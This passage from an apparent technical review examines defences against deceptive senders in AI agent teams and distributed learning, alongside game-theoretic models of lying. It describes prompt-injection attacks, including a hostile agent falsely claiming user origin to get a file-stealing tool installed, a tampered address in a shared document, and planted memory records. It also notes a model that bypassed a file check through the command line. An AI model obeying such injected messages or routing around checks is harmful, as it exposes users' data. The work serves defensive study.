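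A higher $F$ would be safer, but the network may not have enough links to support it. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) simulates a network of 100 agents with three neighbours each, two of them malicious. The theorem does not cover how the trimming rule behaves there. If the network is fixed, there might therefore be no value of $F$ that is both high enough for the likely number of liars and low enough for the available links.

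### Robust merging rules in distributed learning

Defences also depend on a limit on the number of liars when many devices train a model together. If fewer than half of the devices lie, the median of each parameter stays within the range of the honest values. This held throughout Fang and colleagues' main experiments, but liars who tailored their messages to the median still raised the error rate, and raised it further when they could see every device's data.

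A bound on each parameter doesn't directly limit the model's errors, because the liars can push thousands of parameters slightly in harmful directions in every round. Knowing the rule and the honest data helps them choose those directions. So a better-informed attacker may do more of the harm that a guarantee permits, even when the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows.

Peng and colleagues' lower bound shows that a better merging rule can't remove this problem entirely when honest devices have different data. A designer can reduce it by making their data more alike, if privacy and the task allow, or by admitting fewer devices that might lie.

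### Limiting what a message can cause

Voting and trimming need several messages about the same question, but a language-model agent may have only one document or request. Its designer can instead assume that the model will sometimes believe a lie, and limit what can happen when it does.

Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in 2025 with CaMeL, a design for agents that use tools such as email. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan. The other reads untrusted material, such as web pages, but can't use tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

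Suppose a user asks the agent to send confidential notes to a colleague whose address is in a shared document, and an attacker has changed that address. The model that reads the document may well return the false address, but the program tracks it as coming from an untrusted source and can block the message. This works however cleverly the attacker words the document, because the rule depends on where the data came from.

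The rule would also block the genuine address if it came from the same document. Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether to trust the document, ask the user to confirm the address, or give up on the task.

CaMeL reportedly stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, and agents complete about as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. But Nasr and colleagues left out designs with fixed plans, such as CaMeL, when they searched for adaptive attacks.

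The protection depends on the user's request being honest, the rules covering every harmful action, and the program tracking data correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) questions whether the last condition holds. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and the paper argues that some of Python's features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. Languages designed for such proofs exist, but fewer developers know them.

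Even a perfect version wouldn't check whether messages are true. If an agent falsely reports that a supplier is reliable, the receiver may choose that supplier without breaking any rule. AgentSys, which lets agents pass on only data in a fixed format, has the same gap, because a false number can fit the format. Such restrictions can still prevent unauthorised actions.

Teams of agents also need more flexibility than a single assistant. A plan based only on the user's request works when the steps are known at the start, but agents that divide a job among themselves often have to act on requests nobody could have foreseen. The designer must then decide which agents may make which requests, and an agent with permission to request payments can still misuse it.

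### Labels and proof of origin

To apply such permissions, the receiver needs to know who sent a message. An easy alternative is to tell the language model where the message came from and let it decide. Han (2026) tested this in *The Envelope Layer* with messages sent through Agent-to-Agent, a standard protocol that lets one agent give tasks to another. The "envelope" is the information that accompanies a message, such as who sent it and how far the receiver should trust it.

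In each run, a hostile agent asked another to install a tool that would steal a decoy file. Han ran three agent programs (OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes) on five language models each. A weak label identified the message only as coming from another agent. A strong label added a warning not to trust the message, and a standing instruction repeated that warning. In half of the main experiment's runs, the attacker falsely claimed that the message came directly from the user.

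The table shows how often the model failed to refuse. Each figure covers 100 runs.

| Program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Weak label, false claim | Strong label, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 86% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 49% | 52% |
| Hermes | – | 72% | 34% | 71% | 52% |

The strong label clearly helped against the ordinary attack, but exactly how much is less certain because Han tested the unlabelled agents at a different time. In a smaller comparison on a single day, the weak label lowered the rates by only 10 and 17 percentage points, and chance could explain either difference.

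One false sentence removed the strong label's advantage over the weak one in Claude Code, but not in OpenClaw. The attack was static, using the same sentence every time, and an attacker who could experiment might do better. Labels therefore aren't a defence that holds whatever the adversary knows, because the label and the false sentence both reach the model as text and the model may treat either as true.

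Other text can outweigh the label too. When Claude Code had a stored record of an earlier success with the same kind of task, the rate with a strong label rose from 10% to 80% on one of the five models, with 20 runs per condition. A record of an earlier failure lowered it to 0%. An adversary who could plant or earn a favourable record might therefore benefit from it, as a liar benefits from building up a reputation.

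A digital signature would be stronger than a label because the program could verify it without relying on the model. It should stop an outsider from posing as the user, although Han didn't test signed messages. But the hostile agent in the experiment had valid credentials, so a signature would correctly identify it as an agent allowed to send tasks. Signatures therefore wouldn't stop the ordinary attack, which involved no false claim.

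Restrictions outside the model added protection. In the main experiment's 1,200 runs, the model failed to refuse 591 times. The surrounding program stopped 234 of those attacks, the attacker obtained the file in 340, and the rest failed partway.

The strong label and these restrictions also interfered with harmless tasks. In a separate test, OpenClaw completed every harmless task, but one type of task was delayed by 13 to 19 seconds. In Claude Code, the success rate for registering a harmless calculator fell from 95% to 15% with one language model, mostly because a check on sensitive files blocked the change. With another model, it fell from 100% to 0% because the model refused.

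A third model still succeeded every time, but in several runs it bypassed the file check by making the change through the command line. Its work was legitimate, but a deceived agent could use the same route. A restriction provides a guarantee only if it covers every way of carrying out the action, and an attacker who knows the system will look for one that the designer missed.

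## Is a better-informed sender always more harmful?

In most of the experiments so far, adversaries did more harm when they knew about the defence. If a sender wants only to do harm and the receiver's rule is fixed, extra knowledge can't weaken the sender's best attack. But many senders want something else, such as a sale or a larger share of a budget, and harm the receiver only as a side effect. The receiver may also know how the sender behaves and adjust its rule. In some of these cases, the receiver is better off with a better-informed sender.

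### The sender-receiver game

In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows something that the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then acts, and the action affects both of them. Economists usually start from a version that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The sender observes a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver chooses an action $a$. Their payoffs are

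$$U_R = -(a-\omega)^2, \qquad U_S = -(a-\omega-b)^2$$

The receiver wants its action to match the truth, while the sender wants the action to be higher than the truth by a known amount $b$, the bias. Economists call this "cheap talk" because messages don't directly affect payoffs and the receiver can't check them.

Suppose $b$ is 0.12. A sender who thinks the receiver believes everything will report $\omega + 0.12$. A receiver who knows this can subtract 0.12 and recover the truth exactly. But a sender who expects the subtraction will exaggerate more, the receiver will then subtract more, and so on.

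Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reveals only which interval contains the number. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the sender's bias. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, which meet at 0.26, and the receiver chooses their midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender who observes exactly 0.26 prefers an action of 0.38, halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong interval. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the messages contain no information.

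The table gives the receiver's average squared error for a bias of 0.12.

| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's error |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the receiver believes everything | Knows this and subtracts the bias | 0 |
| Thinks the receiver believes everything | Believes everything | 0.014 at most |
| Fully informed | Fully informed | 0.035 |
| Sends nothing | Guesses 0.5 | 0.083 |

The better-informed sender is more harmful here, but it also harms itself. Its average squared error, measured from the action it wants, is 0.050 in equilibrium and 0.014 when the receiver just subtracts the bias.

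Language models mostly behave like the less informed sender. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had eight models play the sender and told them the number, the bias and the payoffs. The models usually reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The receiver was a statistical rule fitted to each model's messages, so it could undo the exaggeration, and the sender gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

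Some of the models could be vaguer when prompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the others almost never did. The receiver had been built to read the first number in each message, so when this hint led GPT-5.5 to name intervals, the receiver appeared to learn very little from it. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, the messages scored 0.17 before the researchers corrected the decoding rule and 0.54 afterwards. A receiver that misjudges how a sender communicates can lose most of the information in the sender's messages, even if the sender isn't hiding it.

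### Four kinds of survey respondent

The sender's bias in that game is fixed, and the receiver knows it. In *On the Impact of Bounded Rationality in Strategic Data Gathering*, Anand and Akyol (2024) studied senders whose biases vary. Their example is a survey that asks people to rate a new plastic product from 1 to 4. Each respondent has a true opinion $X$ and a bias $S$ that reflects their attitude to climate change. Strategic respondents want the survey's estimate to be close to $X+S$, while the survey's designer wants it close to $X$ but can't observe anyone's bias.

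Anand and Akyol compared four populations:

| Population | What the respondents assume about the receiver |
|---|---|
| Honest | They give their true opinion, so it doesn't matter |
| Convinced that the receiver is naive | It takes every answer at face value |
| Boundedly rational | A mix of honest respondents, respondents who think the receiver is naive, and respondents who think it allows for those two groups only |
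| Fully informed | It interprets their answers as well as possible |

The respondents who think the receiver is naive resemble naive adversaries, although they want to influence the result and not to ruin it.

The receiver's error was lowest with honest respondents. It was higher when all respondents were convinced that the receiver was naive than when they were fully informed, although Anand and Akyol had expected fully informed respondents to cause the most error. The boundedly rational mix also caused more error than the fully informed population once it contained enough strategic respondents. These comparisons come from a single setting, in which opinions and biases have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, so they show that the expected order can reverse but not how often it does.

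A simplified example shows why it can happen. Suppose $X$ and $S$ are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the sender can report any number. If it reports $X + \alpha S$, the receiver's best estimate is the report divided by $1+\alpha^2$. The average squared errors, each measured from what that side wants, are then

$$\text{receiver: } \frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2} \qquad\qquad \text{sender: } 2 - \frac{1+2\alpha}{1+\alpha^2}$$

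| Sender | Report | Receiver's error | Sender's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $X$ | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fully informed | $X + 0.62S$ | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Convinced that the receiver is naive | $X + S$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A sender who thinks the receiver is naive adds its whole bias to its report. The receiver can't separate the bias from the sender's opinion, so it halves every report, which also pulls the estimate away from what the sender wanted. A fully informed sender foresees this and exaggerates less. The receiver can then trust the reports more, and both sides do better.

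The receiver benefits only because it knows which kind of sender it faces. In Anand and Akyol's model, it knows the mix of types and exactly how each type turns opinions into answers. Without that knowledge, the receiver in the example could take reports of $X+S$ at face value, and its error would be 1.00, the same as with no reports. It could also halve an honest sender's reports, and its error would be 0.25 instead of zero.

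The fully informed sender must also be unable to change its reporting rule in secret. Once the receiver expects $X + 0.62S$, the sender could gain by exaggerating more. Anand and Akyol assume that senders choose their rules first and that the receiver knows them. Crawford and Sobel's sender can't commit to a rule, so its knowledge makes both sides worse off.

Finally, the sender and receiver must have some interests in common. If the sender aims only to maximise the receiver's loss, the receiver has a rule, possibly a random one, that keeps its expected loss to at most some value $v$ whatever the sender does, and a fully informed sender can force an expected loss of $v$. The receiver could use the same rule against a less informed sender and still have an expected loss of no more than $v$. So a receiver that knows which sender it faces never does worse against the less informed one. The liar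 in Mitchell and colleagues' picture task also aimed only to maximise the receiver's loss, so Anand and Akyol's result gives no reason to prefer an informed version of that liar.

### Telling the sender how its messages will be read

The receiver can also move first by announcing how it will interpret each message. *Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2020) gives an example with three possible values. To illustrate, suppose an agent reports whether its job needs a small, medium or large part of a shared budget. The table gives the agent's payoffs.

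| Actual need | Receiver concludes "small" | Receiver concludes "medium" | Receiver concludes "large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Medium | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large | −2 | −1 | 0 |

If the receiver believes every report, an agent with a small job reports "medium". An agent with a medium job does equally well reporting "medium" or "large", and one with a large job tells the truth. In the worst case, the receiver identifies only large jobs correctly.

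Now suppose the receiver announces that it will treat "medium" as "large". An agent with a small job would like the receiver to conclude "medium", but no report will lead to that conclusion any more. The agent would rather the receiver conclude "small" than "large", so it tells the truth. The receiver deliberately misjudges every medium job, but it now identifies both small and large ones, so it gets two of the three values right instead of one.

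This rule works only if the sender knows about it. An agent that still thought the receiver believed everything would report "medium" for a small job, and the receiver would conclude "large". The agent's payoff would be −1, and the receiver would again identify only large jobs. Under this rule, the uninformed sender does more harm than the informed one. A receiver that relies on changing the sender's incentives should therefore publish its rule, but one that relies on catching lies may gain a little from secrecy.

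Vora and Kulkarni also found the largest number of values that a receiver can recover without error. Two values are linked if, when one of them is true, the sender would be at least as happy for the receiver to conclude the other. The receiver can recover every value in a set that contains no linked pair, but it can't guarantee more values than the largest such set contains. In the example, "medium" is linked to both other values, so the best set is "small" and "large". Trying to recover more values gives the sender more ways to lie, and trying to recover fewer wastes information that the sender would have reported truthfully.

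By the same reasoning, the method fails against a saboteur, who always prefers the receiver to be wrong. Every value is then linked to every other, so the largest set contains only one value, which the receiver could have guessed without any message.

*Achievable Rates for Information Extraction from a Strategic Sender* (2023), by the same researchers, allows the receiver to make errors as long as these become very rare as the series of reports gets longer. The receiver can then accept only series in which each value appears about as often as expected. If 30% of a factory's parts are normally faulty, the receiver might accept only reports that list 30 faults in 100 parts. A sender who wants to hide a fault then has to report a good part as faulty instead. Whether this makes honesty worthwhile depends on the sender's preferences. When there are only two possible values and those preferences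 fail a certain condition, the receiver's chance of error approaches 100% whatever rule it announces.

### How liars use the trust that honest senders earn

In Vora and Kulkarni's model, the receiver knows the sender's preferences. In most teams, a receiver knows at best that some senders are honest and some are not, and this uncertainty can help the dishonest ones.

If everybody knows that the sender's and receiver's interests are opposed, and both are fully rational, messages achieve nothing. In his lecture *Deceived while Rational?* (2019), Crawford explains that an informative message would help the receiver and so hurt the sender, who would do better to make it uninformative. The receiver therefore ignores it. Yet deception often works. Before the D-Day landings in 1944, the Allies placed a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary. The Germans concentrated too much of their defence at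 Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. (Crawford admits that this simplifies the history.)

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explains such lies by assuming that some players may not be fully rational. In some of his main cases, rational players exploit the others without being fooled themselves.

As before, only the sender sees how a fair coin lands. A share $q$ of senders are honest, and the rest want the receiver to be wrong. The receiver knows $q$ but can't tell who is honest.

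| Honest senders | What the receiver does | How often a dishonest sender fools it | How often it is wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | Guesses | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | Believes every report | 100% | 10% |

When most senders are honest, the receiver is right to believe what it hears, so each liar deceives it every time. The receiver is better off overall, but each remaining liar does twice as much harm.

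In this model, knowledge makes the liar more dangerous. A liar who wrongly expected the receiver to reverse every report would tell the truth, and a trusting receiver would benefit. Crawford's lecture gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms* of a sender who predicts correctly. A general lights campfires on the road where his troops are waiting, expecting his enemy to think the fires are a trick. The enemy does, takes that road and is caught, even though the message was true.

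*Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) adds the possibility that the receiver is naive. Strategic senders then exaggerate, strategic receivers become sceptical, and different senders end up making the same claims. A strategic receiver may even respond to a stronger claim with a more moderate action.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Senders rate products from 1 to 10, and every true quality is equally likely. Half the senders are honest, and the others always claim 10. A product rated 9 really is a 9, because only honest senders give that rating. Products rated 10 have an average quality of only 5.9, so a careful buyer prefers the 9. Dishonest senders may still prefer to claim 10 if enough buyers are naive. If 80% of buyers take ratings literally, buyers' average estimate of a product rated 10 is 9.2, slightly higher than their estimate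 of 9 for a product rated 9.

*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) also finds an equilibrium in which senders inflate their language because some receivers are naive, and the inflated language deceives those receivers. A team where only some agents check messages could have the same problem. Liars may target the agents that don't check, even if the others discount what they say.

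### When the receiver can check some claims

In all of these games, the receiver cannot verify messages. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) ran tournaments between language models in which the receiver could check some claims. The sender played a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or a used-car seller. It knew 12 or 24 facts and could state, misstate or omit each one. The receiver estimated all the facts and could pay to check a few of them, though half were impossible to check. If a fully reliable check exposed a lie, the sender lost everything it had gained by persuasion. Both models knew these rules, including which claims the receiver could check.

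Mahmud and colleagues varied how much the receiver could verify in one pair, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender lied much more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate then, and least accurate when it could check nothing. As claims became harder to verify, the receiver also rejected more true claims and assumed the worst about missing facts more often.

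A suspicious receiver could still do well. In the full tournament of five models, GPT-5 mini wrongly rejected true claims more than any other receiver, doing so for 22% of the facts, weighted by importance. It still had the highest average payoff, 0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1 mini rejected the fewest true claims, and its estimates were nearly as accurate as the others', but it spent so much on checks that its payoff averaged −0.09.

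As a sender, GPT-4.1 mini never lied, though it left out more than half of the facts, weighted by importance. Its average payoff was 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the best senders, so lying brought at most a modest advantage when the receiver could check some claims. Mahmud and colleagues excluded messages that try to manipulate the receiver outside the game, such as planted instructions.

The three versions differed in how much the receiver could check, but the sender was equally well informed in each. The receiver judged the facts best when it could verify everything the sender said. A designer can therefore make an informed sender less harmful by making more of its claims checkable. The receiver then has to decide how to interpret the sender's omissions.

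## How can a designer weigh the naive case against the informed case?

Publishing a rule can change what a self-interested sender reports, but it doesn't help against a saboteur. A designer defending against saboteurs has to choose among imperfect defences without knowing which kind of adversary to expect. The choice is easy if one defence is at least as good as the others against every kind, as Mitchell and colleagues' cross-check was in the picture task. Otherwise, the choice depends on how likely each kind is and how much harm it would do.

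### Three decision rules

In the five-agent example, reputation scores work better than equal weights against a naive liar but worse against an informed one.

A third scheme might keep the scores but cap each agent's weight at 0.3, so that an informed liar can cause an error of at most 3. But when the scheme takes weight from a highly trusted honest agent, it has to give that weight to the others, including the liar. Suppose this raises a naive liar's weight from 0.02 to 0.05, which raises the error it can cause to 0.5.

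| Scheme | Error, naive liar | Error, informed liar | Regret, naive liar | Regret, informed liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation, no cap | 0.2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Reputation, capped | 0.5 | 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 |

"Regret" is the extra error compared with the best scheme in the table for that liar.

One rule is to choose the scheme with the lowest expected harm. If $q$ is the probability that the adversary is informed, the expected error of defence $d$ is

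$$(1-q)\,H(d,\text{naive}) + q\,H(d,\text{informed})$$

This gives $0.2 + 4.8q$ without the cap, $0.5 + 2.5q$ with it, and 2 for equal weights. Moving to a more cautious scheme pays off once $q$ exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{\text{extra harm from a naive liar}}{\text{extra harm from a naive liar} + \text{harm avoided from an informed one}}$$

The cap does 0.3 worse than uncapped reputation against a naive liar and 2 better against an informed one, so the break-even point $q^*$ is 0.3/2.3, or about 0.13. Equal weights do another 1.5 worse than the cap against a naive liar and another 1 better against an informed one, so the second break-even point is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Uncapped reputation is therefore best when $q$ is below 0.13, the cap when it is between 0.13 and 0.6, and equal weights when it is above 0.6. A designer who is confident that $q$ is between 15% and 55% can choose the cap without knowing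 $q$ exactly.

The second rule is to choose the scheme with the lowest worst-case harm. The worst errors are 5, 3 and 2, so the designer would choose equal weights. This rule doesn't require an estimate of $q$, but it leaves out how well each scheme does against naive liars, so the designer would choose equal weights even if only one liar in a million were informed.

The third rule is to choose the scheme with the lowest worst-case regret. The largest regrets are 3 without the cap, 1 with it and 1.8 for equal weights, so the designer would choose the cap. This rule accounts for both liars without an estimate of $q$. However, regret depends on which alternatives the designer considers. Before the cap was an option, the designer would have chosen equal weights under the same rule.

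A designer could also choose at random, using the cap with a probability of 72% and equal weights otherwise. This lowers the largest expected regret from 1 to 0.72. But that figure is an average over many teams or rounds, and a designer who chooses only once still ends up with one scheme or the other.

All three rules depend on how the designer measures harm. If harm grows with the square of the error, because large errors are disproportionately dangerous, the break-even points fall to about 0.013 and 0.43. A 2% chance of an informed liar would then justify the cap.

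They also depend on how thoroughly somebody has tested the schemes. If a weak test attack had put the uncapped scheme's error against an informed liar at 2.5 instead of 5, that scheme would have looked better than the capped one against both liars. All three schemes in the example are equally accurate when nobody lies, but real defences often differ in this, so the designer also has to estimate how often there will be no adversary.

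### Hedging between two opponents

A designer can vary the settings of many defences continuously, so there are far more than three options. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) describes a way to search such a range for poker. The player has a model of how an opponent usually plays. The strategy that wins the most against the model, called the best response, can lose badly if the opponent plays differently. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent but wins relatively little from weak ones.

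Their compromise, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible against the player's strategy. If $U(d,a)$ is what the player expects to win with strategy $d$ against opponent $a$, the method solves

$$\max_d \left[\, p\,U(d, a_{\text{model}}) + (1-p)\min_a U(d,a) \right]$$

If the model is a naive adversary and $1-p$ equals $q$, this is the expected-harm rule applied to every possible strategy. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, describe the calculation as one game made of two copies of the original, with a hidden chance move deciding which copy is played. The opponent has to follow the model in one copy and can play freely in the other. Preparing for a blend of the model and an ordinary equilibrium player would not be enough, because the free opponent knows that the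 player is hedging and exploits this.

When $p$ is 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and when $p$ is 1, it is the best response to the model. Values in between give strategies that form a curve when their winnings against the modelled opponent are plotted against their exploitability. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the game's normal value a perfect opponent could win from it. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy can win more against the model than one on the curve without also being more exploitable.

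In their poker games, a player who starts from the best response can remove most of the exploitability by giving up a small part of the winnings. The reputation schemes follow a similar pattern. The cap reduces the harm from an informed liar by 2 units and increases the harm from a naive one by only 0.3, but the next step towards safety adds much more harm from the naive liar for each unit it removes from the informed one.

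Johanson and colleagues tested the method on seven programs that play a two-player form of Texas Hold'em. They set $p$ for each opponent so that a perfect player could win only about 100 thousandths of a bet per hand from the restricted response. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750. The table shows average winnings in the same unit for four of the seven. The "others" are the remaining six programs and a near-equilibrium strategy.

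| Modelled program | Near-equilibrium strategy against it | Best response against it | Best response against the others | Restricted response against it | Restricted response against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |

The best response to A60 won very large amounts from A60 but lost heavily to every other program, including A80, another weak player. The restricted response won about a quarter as much from A60 and roughly broke even against the others.

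The near-equilibrium strategy still won more than any of the restricted responses in the table against the same groups of other opponents, with winnings between 51 and 62. A player with no idea who the opponent is should therefore use the equilibrium strategy. The restricted response is worthwhile only if there is some reason to believe the model of the opponent.

However, the model doesn't have to be exactly right. In another test, a player switched among four restricted responses during a match according to how well each was doing. Against two programs that none of the four responses was modelled on, it won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did. A player that switched among four best responses did poorly against those programs.

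Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, consider it "excessively conservative" to assume that an opponent who departs from the model plays perfectly. They argue that it makes more sense for a player who is fairly confident in the model to prepare for small departures. They show that such departures have little effect, since the player's expected payoff changes by less than $\epsilon$ if payoffs never exceed $M$ in absolute value, the opponent has at most $N$ actions, and the model is wrong about the probability of each by less than $\epsilon/(MN)$.

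That argument works for opponents with slightly unusual habits but not for adversaries who know the defence. A liar that stays honest until the receiver trusts it is very different from one that lies from the start, so a designer who prepared only for small departures from the naive liar would miss it.

A designer could apply the method to a message filter by training the filter against a frozen naive liar in a share $p$ of episodes and against a liar that keeps learning in the rest. The poker results suggest that the filter would lose little of its protection against the naive liar. None of the message-filter experiments described earlier tested this.

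### Changing the odds as evidence arrives

A designer can also start cautiously and raise $p$ once the opponent's behaviour supports the model. Li and Huang (2026) adjust $p$ during play in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. Johanson and Bowling's earlier *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* varies $p$ between decisions, so that the player relies on the model more where it has more data.

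Their agent begins with a near-equilibrium strategy and counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a habit as real only when a confidence interval for its frequency lies clearly outside the normal range, and then assumes the smallest departure from normal that fits the data. It computes restricted responses for increasing values of $p$ and rejects any against which a perfect opponent could win more than a fixed amount.

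The main test used Leduc hold'em, a form of poker played with a six-card deck. The agent played 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand. The table shows how much each method had gained over equilibrium play by the end, and the exploitability of the riskiest strategy it used.

| Method | Average gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
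| Best response to the model in half of hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, $p$ adjusted within the budget | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Alternating between the best response and equilibrium play won about as much as the two restricted methods but was more than ten times as exploitable. Adjusting $p$ brought only a small gain over fixing it at 0.5, but nobody would have known in advance that 0.5 was safe. In a smaller test, fixing $p$ at 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%.

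An opponent can also pretend to be naive. Li and Huang tested their agent against an opponent that played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best possible reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget.

This is the strategy of the informed liar that builds up a reputation. Past behaviour can't prove that an adversary is naive, because the adversary chooses how to behave. The budget still protects the agent because it is calculated from the agent's own strategy, not from evidence about the opponent. The cap of 0.3 also protects the receiver, since the liar's error can't exceed 3 however good its record is.

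Milec and colleagues describe another safe way to exploit an opponent, developed by Ganzfried and Sandholm, in which the player never risks more than it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. In the reputation example, equal weights guarantee an error of at most 2 per round. If a liar tells the truth for two rounds, it gives up the chance to cause a total error of 4. The receiver can then risk an error of 5 in the third round, because the total over three rounds would be 5 instead of 6. The method limits only the total error, so the error in a single round can exceed 2.

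Li and Huang's method is slow because it is cautious. Against 12 opponents who made small mistakes across many decisions, it had begun to exploit only one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of the game, it won nothing in 800 hands from three opponents whose rare blunders were worth at least 1.30 chips per hand.

The guarantee also requires a game small enough for a computer to find the perfect opponent exactly. For a learned message filter or a team of language-model agents, a designer can only search for strong attacks, so a defence that seems within the budget may exceed it.

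### What worst-case protection costs

In *Exploiting an Adversary's Intentions in Graphical Coordination Games*, Collins and Brown (2020) calculate how much an operator loses by always planning for the most harmful adversary. Each agent in their network chooses between two options, x and y. Two linked agents earn something if they choose the same option, and more if that option is x. The adversary gives agents fake neighbours that always choose y.

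The operator must choose the network's layout without knowing what the adversary wants. A "malicious" adversary wants to minimise the agents' total payoff, while an "advertiser" only wants as many agents as possible to choose y. Both see the network and respond to it as well as they can, so the operator is uncertain about the adversary's aims but not its knowledge.

To illustrate the formulas, suppose there are 200 agents and 100 links. Two linked agents each earn 1.8 if they agree on x and 1 if they agree on y, and every agent that chooses y loses 0.7. The total payoff without an attack is 360. The table shows how much of that payoff remains when the adversary has 180 fake neighbours.

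| Layout | Total payoff, advertiser | Total payoff, malicious adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One dense cluster of 15 agents, 185 agents without links | 234 | 127 |
| 100 separate pairs | 180 | 180 |

In the first layout, an advertiser targets the unlinked agents, which are easy to win over and contribute nothing to the total, while a malicious adversary attacks the cluster. The pairs protect best against a malicious adversary, but they reduce the payoff by 23% if the adversary is an advertiser. The cluster gives the higher expected payoff unless the probability of a malicious adversary is above about 51%.

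How much an operator loses by being cautious depends on the adversary's strength. With 150 or fewer fake neighbours, a single long chain of agents is close to the best layout against both adversaries, and planning for the malicious one loses at most about 3%. Collins and Brown prove that this loss shrinks as the network grows. With 261 or more, the pairs are the best of the three layouts against both. With 151 to 260, the operator has to give up a lot against one adversary to be safe from the other.

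*A risk-security tradeoff in graphical coordination games* (Paarporn, Alizadeh and Marden, 2019) studies an operator who is unsure what kind of attack to expect. The operator can't change the network but can make option x seem more or less valuable to the agents than it really is. A broad attack gives every agent one fake neighbour, while a focused attack forces some agents to stick to one option. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how far the agents can fall short of the best possible total payoff when agreement on x is really worth 50% more than agreement on y.

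| How much more x seems to be worth | Worst loss, broad attack | Worst loss, focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the true value) | 67% | 0% |
| 100% | 33% | 25% |
| Just over 150% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% or just over 150%, chosen by coin toss | 33% on average | 20% on average |

Complete protection against either kind of attack leaves the agents badly exposed to the other. The coin toss does better than the middle setting. Paarporn and colleagues show that, in general, choosing at random significantly improves the trade-off.

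A defender can also protect against the worst case without lowering its payoff. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, objects that worst-case protection leads to "exceedingly conservative play". He proposes assuming that an opponent tries to do maximum harm with some stated probability and otherwise pursues its own interests. In his example, a defender guards three targets, and the recommended strategy changes when that probability reaches 0.314 and again at 0.569. But his payoff table shows that the worst-case strategy guarantees the defender −0.96, the same as its payoff in the ordinary equilibrium. A designer should therefore calculate how much worst-case protection would lower the payoff in the case at hand before rejecting it as too conservative.

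### When the defence changes the odds

The main objection to weighing the two cases by $q$ is that $q$ changes. Adversaries learn about a defence by encountering it, as the attackers who improved over repeated attempts did. Suppose 5% of adversaries are informed when a team starts using a reputation scheme, and a tenth of the naive ones learn about it each month. After one month, $q$ is 14.5%, and the cap is already better than uncapped reputation. After nine months, $q$ is 63%, and equal weights are best.

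A designer who can't replace the defence later should use the average of $q$ over the defence's lifetime. In this example the average is 43% over one year, which favours the cap, and 64% over two years, which favours equal weights.

Moreover, $q$ can depend on which defence the designer chooses. By learning how a scheme works, a liar can increase the error it causes by 4.8 if there is no cap and by 2.5 if there is one. Under equal weights it gains nothing. Suppose an adversary makes the effort to learn only if the gain is large enough:

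| Gain needed to make learning worthwhile | Error, no cap | Error, capped | Error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the middle row, the cap works very well because it makes learning about the scheme no longer worth an adversary's effort. A designer who estimated $q$ from attacks on the uncapped scheme would have expected every adversary to be informed and chosen equal weights.

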